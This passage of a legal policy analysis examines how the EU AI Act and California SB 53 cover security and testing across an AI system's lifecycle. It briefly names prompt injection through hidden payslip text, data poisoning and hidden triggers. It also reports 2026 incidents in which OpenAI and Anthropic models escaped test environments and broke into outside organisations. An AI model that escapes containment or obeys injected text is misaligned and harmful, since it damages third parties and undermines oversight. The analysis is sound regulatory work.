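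Batzolis and colleagues consider the handoff from model to distribution the most important, because the provider formally releases the model and outside regulators become involved. But the company in the example has released only a general-purpose model, so the authority, not the company, must declare that the benefits system meets the high-risk requirements. Under the Act, a provider is anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into service under their own name. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal analysis from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that this can include a system for the provider's own use. The authority is therefore both provider and deployer of the assistant, although it knows very little about how the company trained the model.

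The Act partly addresses this. Parliament and the EU's member states amended it in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus. The amended Article 25 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) requires the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model for it to specify, in a written agreement, the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not.

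In practice, the authority only downloaded the model, and a company whose model has a million downloads is unlikely to sign an agreement with every user. It may not even know which of them use the model for a high-risk purpose. The Act also exempts the providers of many openly published models from supplying technical documentation, though they must still publish a summary of their training data. The authority could insist on a supplier that offers an agreement, but it would have fewer models to choose from.

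An organisation might do better to adapt a ready-made AI system. The original maker would then have to hand over documentation, explain known failures and allow access for testing. However, the maker can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system.

**Distribution to application.** According to Batzolis and colleagues, the deployer becomes accountable for the system's use but typically can't see the decisions that shaped it. In this example, the authority is on both sides of the handoff, so its caseworkers can ask their colleagues how they fine-tuned the model. But neither group can easily find out how the company trained it, so the largest loss of information happens when the authority downloads the model.

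Supervision also divides at that point. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, generally supervises an AI system alone if one company made both the system and its model. The authority built its assistant on someone else's model, so a national regulator would normally supervise the assistant while the AI Office supervised the model. If a hidden trigger caused false payments, the national regulator would see the payments but the AI Office would be better placed to demand the training records, so neither could easily explain the problem alone.

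### The Act's security duties

For high-risk systems, the central security duty is Article 15. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a system must be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, protections must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to:

- data poisoning
- poisoning of pre-trained components
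- inputs designed to make the model err
- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model.

This list matches the main threats to the benefits assistant fairly well. It does not name prompt injection, but white text on a payslip is an input designed to cause the model to make a mistake. The general duty on third parties fits less well, because the authority has authorised applicants to upload documents.

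Article 15 also covers accidents, requiring a system to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, particularly those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. This would apply to the double payment that a late confirmation caused. For systems that continue to learn in use, the provider must also deal with feedback loops. If the authority keeps fine-tuning the assistant on its own approvals, it would probably have to check whether earlier mistakes were influencing later decisions.

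*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that machine-learning researchers study both hostile and accidental causes of error under the name "robustness". The Act deals with most attacks under "cybersecurity" instead, so an engineer who read only the paragraph on robustness would miss the provisions on those attacks.

Nemko Digital, a compliance firm, summarises the separate duties that apply to general-purpose models. All providers need technical documentation (with an exception for open models), a copyright policy and a public summary of training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The risks include loss of control and cyber offence, according to Help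 Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

A voluntary code of practice published in 2025 gives these providers a way to show that they comply. Its security commitments require a company to define which attackers its protections are meant to stop. These must include insiders, non-state outside attackers, and any others the company expects. This resembles RAND's approach of planning for a particular attacker, and the minimum is close to RAND's SL3. The company itself judges whether to expect an attack by a state, and must plan for one if it does.

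The code also applies well before release. As Pistillo notes, companies that sign it agree to assess systemic risks throughout the lifecycle and to continue developing a model only if they find those risks acceptable.

The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so the dates are now:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
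| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to investigate and fine those providers |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in listed uses, including access to essential services |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products |

The benefits assistant falls under the December 2027 date, 16 months later than originally planned. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, also describes a grace period for some systems already on the market. The recitals in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the delay to the lateness of both the technical standards and the national bodies that have to check compliance. Without standards, providers would have had to guess what evidence would satisfy a regulator. But the delay covers the whole of Article 15, including precautions that need no new standard,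 such as checking who has edited the case archive.

### Whether the count supports the conclusion

Batzolis and colleagues are right that most evidence appears late in the lifecycle, but this is partly unavoidable. The authority cannot log payments before the assistant makes any or report an incident before one happens. Even a law with excellent duties at every stage would produce much of its evidence near release and during use.

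Their labels also partly determine the result. They give data selection and alignment strategy as examples of decision-shaping provisions, and both belong to the data and model stages. Their examples of evidence-producing provisions include logging and reporting, which mostly happen later. These definitions made a strong difference between early and late stages likely, whatever the rules contained.

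Some of the paper's labels are also doubtful. The paper treats human oversight under Article 14 as evidence-producing, but whether a caseworker has to approve every payment is among the most consequential decisions about the benefits assistant. It also describes the Act's duties for general-purpose models as evidence-producing. Yet its table places two of these duties, the training-data summary and adversarial testing, at the data and model stages, where the paper counts only one of eleven provisions as evidence-producing. The paper gives totals but not the label for each provision, so a reader can't tell how these two duties were labelled. The table, which is an excerpt, also omits Article 15.

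Batzolis and colleagues acknowledge that the mapping is interpretive and that other analysts might move some provisions to neighbouring stages, but expect the main pattern to remain. Two lawyers could test this by labelling the provisions independently and comparing their answers. It would also help to count the three documents separately, because the current count gives a voluntary suggestion from NIST the same weight as an article of the AI Act, although a regulator can fine a company only for breaching the Act.

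### Whether enforcement is absent at the early stages

The Act's penalty articles contradict the most specific claim, which is that enforcement is heaviest at the later stages, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and "absent" at the data and model stages.

Article 99 provides for fines when providers breach their duties under Article 16, according to *CHAPTER XII*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the penalty provisions. Those duties include ensuring that a high-risk system meets all the technical requirements, among them Article 10 on training data and Article 15 on security. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the same maximum fine for breaching the relevant provisions on general-purpose models, which include Articles 53 and 55.

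| Article | What it covers before release | Fines under | Enforceable from (for the benefits assistant or its model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Quality of training, validation and testing data | Article 99 | December 2027 |
| 15 | Protection against poisoned data and components | Article 99 | December 2027 |
| 53 | Summary of training content | Article 101 | August 2026 |
| 55 (systemic risk only) | Evaluation, risk reduction, security of the model | Article 101 | August 2026 |

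For now, the Act's security duties are more enforceable early in the lifecycle. The Commission can already fine the developer of a highly capable model for poorly protecting its weights, but no regulator can yet fine a benefits office for failing to protect its assistant as Article 15 requires. Even after December 2027, the Act lets each member state decide to what extent it will fine its own public authorities.

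Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission's powers are designed to escalate. The Commission can start by requesting documents and information. It can then evaluate a model, and can require the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine providers who breach the underlying duties, refuse access or give misleading information. Before imposing a fine, it has to share its preliminary findings and let the company respond.

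The AI Office may not have enough staff to use these powers. Before the powers took effect, the news agency Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. They have to oversee companies that run thousands of experiments, most of which leave no trace outside the company.

A narrower version of the claim by Batzolis and colleagues is therefore more convincing. Legal duties and fines do reach the data and model stages, but no outsider routinely checks the work before training begins. A fine two years later may make other developers more careful, but it will not remove the effects of a poisoned web page from a model's weights. The law could require an independent check of selected data records before a large training run. This would be easier for a developer that does a few such runs a year than for every office that fine-tunes a downloaded model.

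### The European inquiries

The map is more useful for exposing another gap, the harm a model causes during training or testing, before release. During tests in summer 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations, including Hugging Face. These organisations could be harmed whether or not the models were on sale.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies, and raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape a test. Citing that report, Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) adds that both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent requests for information.

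Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, did not name the companies but said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. The security questions included whether companies run models in environments that the models can't break out of. The European Commission said its panel of scientific advisers also held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents.

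The inquiries have not yet become formal proceedings. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open them in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the models had broken into any organisations based in the EU.

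### The dispute over the research exemption

Lawyers who doubt that the Commission can act rely on the Act's research exemptions. In the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts a system into service, and Article 2(6) excludes systems and models made and used solely for scientific research. The definition of a general-purpose model, in Springlex's *Article 3 Definitions*, also leaves out models that developers use for research or prototyping before release. Both companies' incidents happened during tests, so on this reading the Act did not apply.

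People familiar with the inquiries made the opposing argument to Bloomberg that the incidents could show a failure to assess risk during internal research. This fits Pistillo's observation that providers of covered models have to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the lifecycle, including development before release. A recital to the Act, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, gives the argument some support. It exempts product research without affecting a company's duties for any system it later releases as a result.

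How strong the Commission's case is probably depends on what happened to each model:

| Status of the tested model | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Already on the EU market when the test took place | Strongest case for the Commission, because Article 2(8) covers activity before release |
| Released in the EU after the test | Arguable: the test itself may be exempt, but the Commission can ask whether the company properly assessed and reduced the risks of the model it released |
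| Never released | Weakest case, because both the exemption and the definition favour the company |

The models reached the real world, but that probably does not make the company's tests "testing in real world conditions", which Article 2(8) does not protect. The Act uses this phrase for tests that a provider deliberately runs outside a laboratory to gather data, and the company thought it had sealed its test environment.

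Besides testing unreleased models, companies also use them for their own work, such as writing code. Pistillo argues that the Act generally covers AI systems in internal use, unless the company developed and uses them solely for scientific research. The argument rests partly on the definition of putting a system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". Pistillo calls the question open. An American company could also argue that it uses the system only in California, outside the Union.

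A good reason to exempt research is that developers have to run dangerous tests to learn what their models can do, and they might run fewer if each one required the same paperwork as a product. But this is a much stronger reason to let them choose what to test than to let them use poorly sealed test environments. Lawmakers could leave the choice of experiments to researchers while requiring them to contain hazardous tests and report any escape.

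The same gap could affect the benefits authority on a smaller scale. Suppose it tests the assistant on old claims before launch, and somebody mistakenly connects the test copy to the live email account, so that hundreds of residents receive letters about other people's claims. Article 2(8) would probably exclude this test from the AI Act, even once the high-risk duties apply. The authority would still have to answer for the leak under data protection law, because the exemption leaves other EU law in force. AI companies likewise remain subject to computer intrusion laws, but many of these require intent, which is hard to prove when nobody told a model to attack a real victim.

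### California's rule on internal use

California deals with internal use more directly. Senate Bill 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to assess and manage catastrophic risk from their own use of those models, as Pistillo notes. On a lifecycle map, this duty belongs before release, and it does not depend on whether the company has put the model on the market.

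But the law covers only catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A break-in at one technology company would probably fall far short of this, although it might show that the developer's containment could fail in a more dangerous case. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, whereas the EU's 3% limit would allow a fine of €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

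California's law therefore explicitly covers the activity whose coverage under EU law is unclear, but it sets a higher threshold for harm and a much lower limit on fines. A better rule for test incidents would explicitly cover testing and internal use, apply to any break-in at an outside organisation, and carry fines large enough to matter to a frontier developer. It would still depend on companies noticing when a model escapes, and they may often fail to notice, so it should also require outside testers to check the containment before a hazardous test begins.
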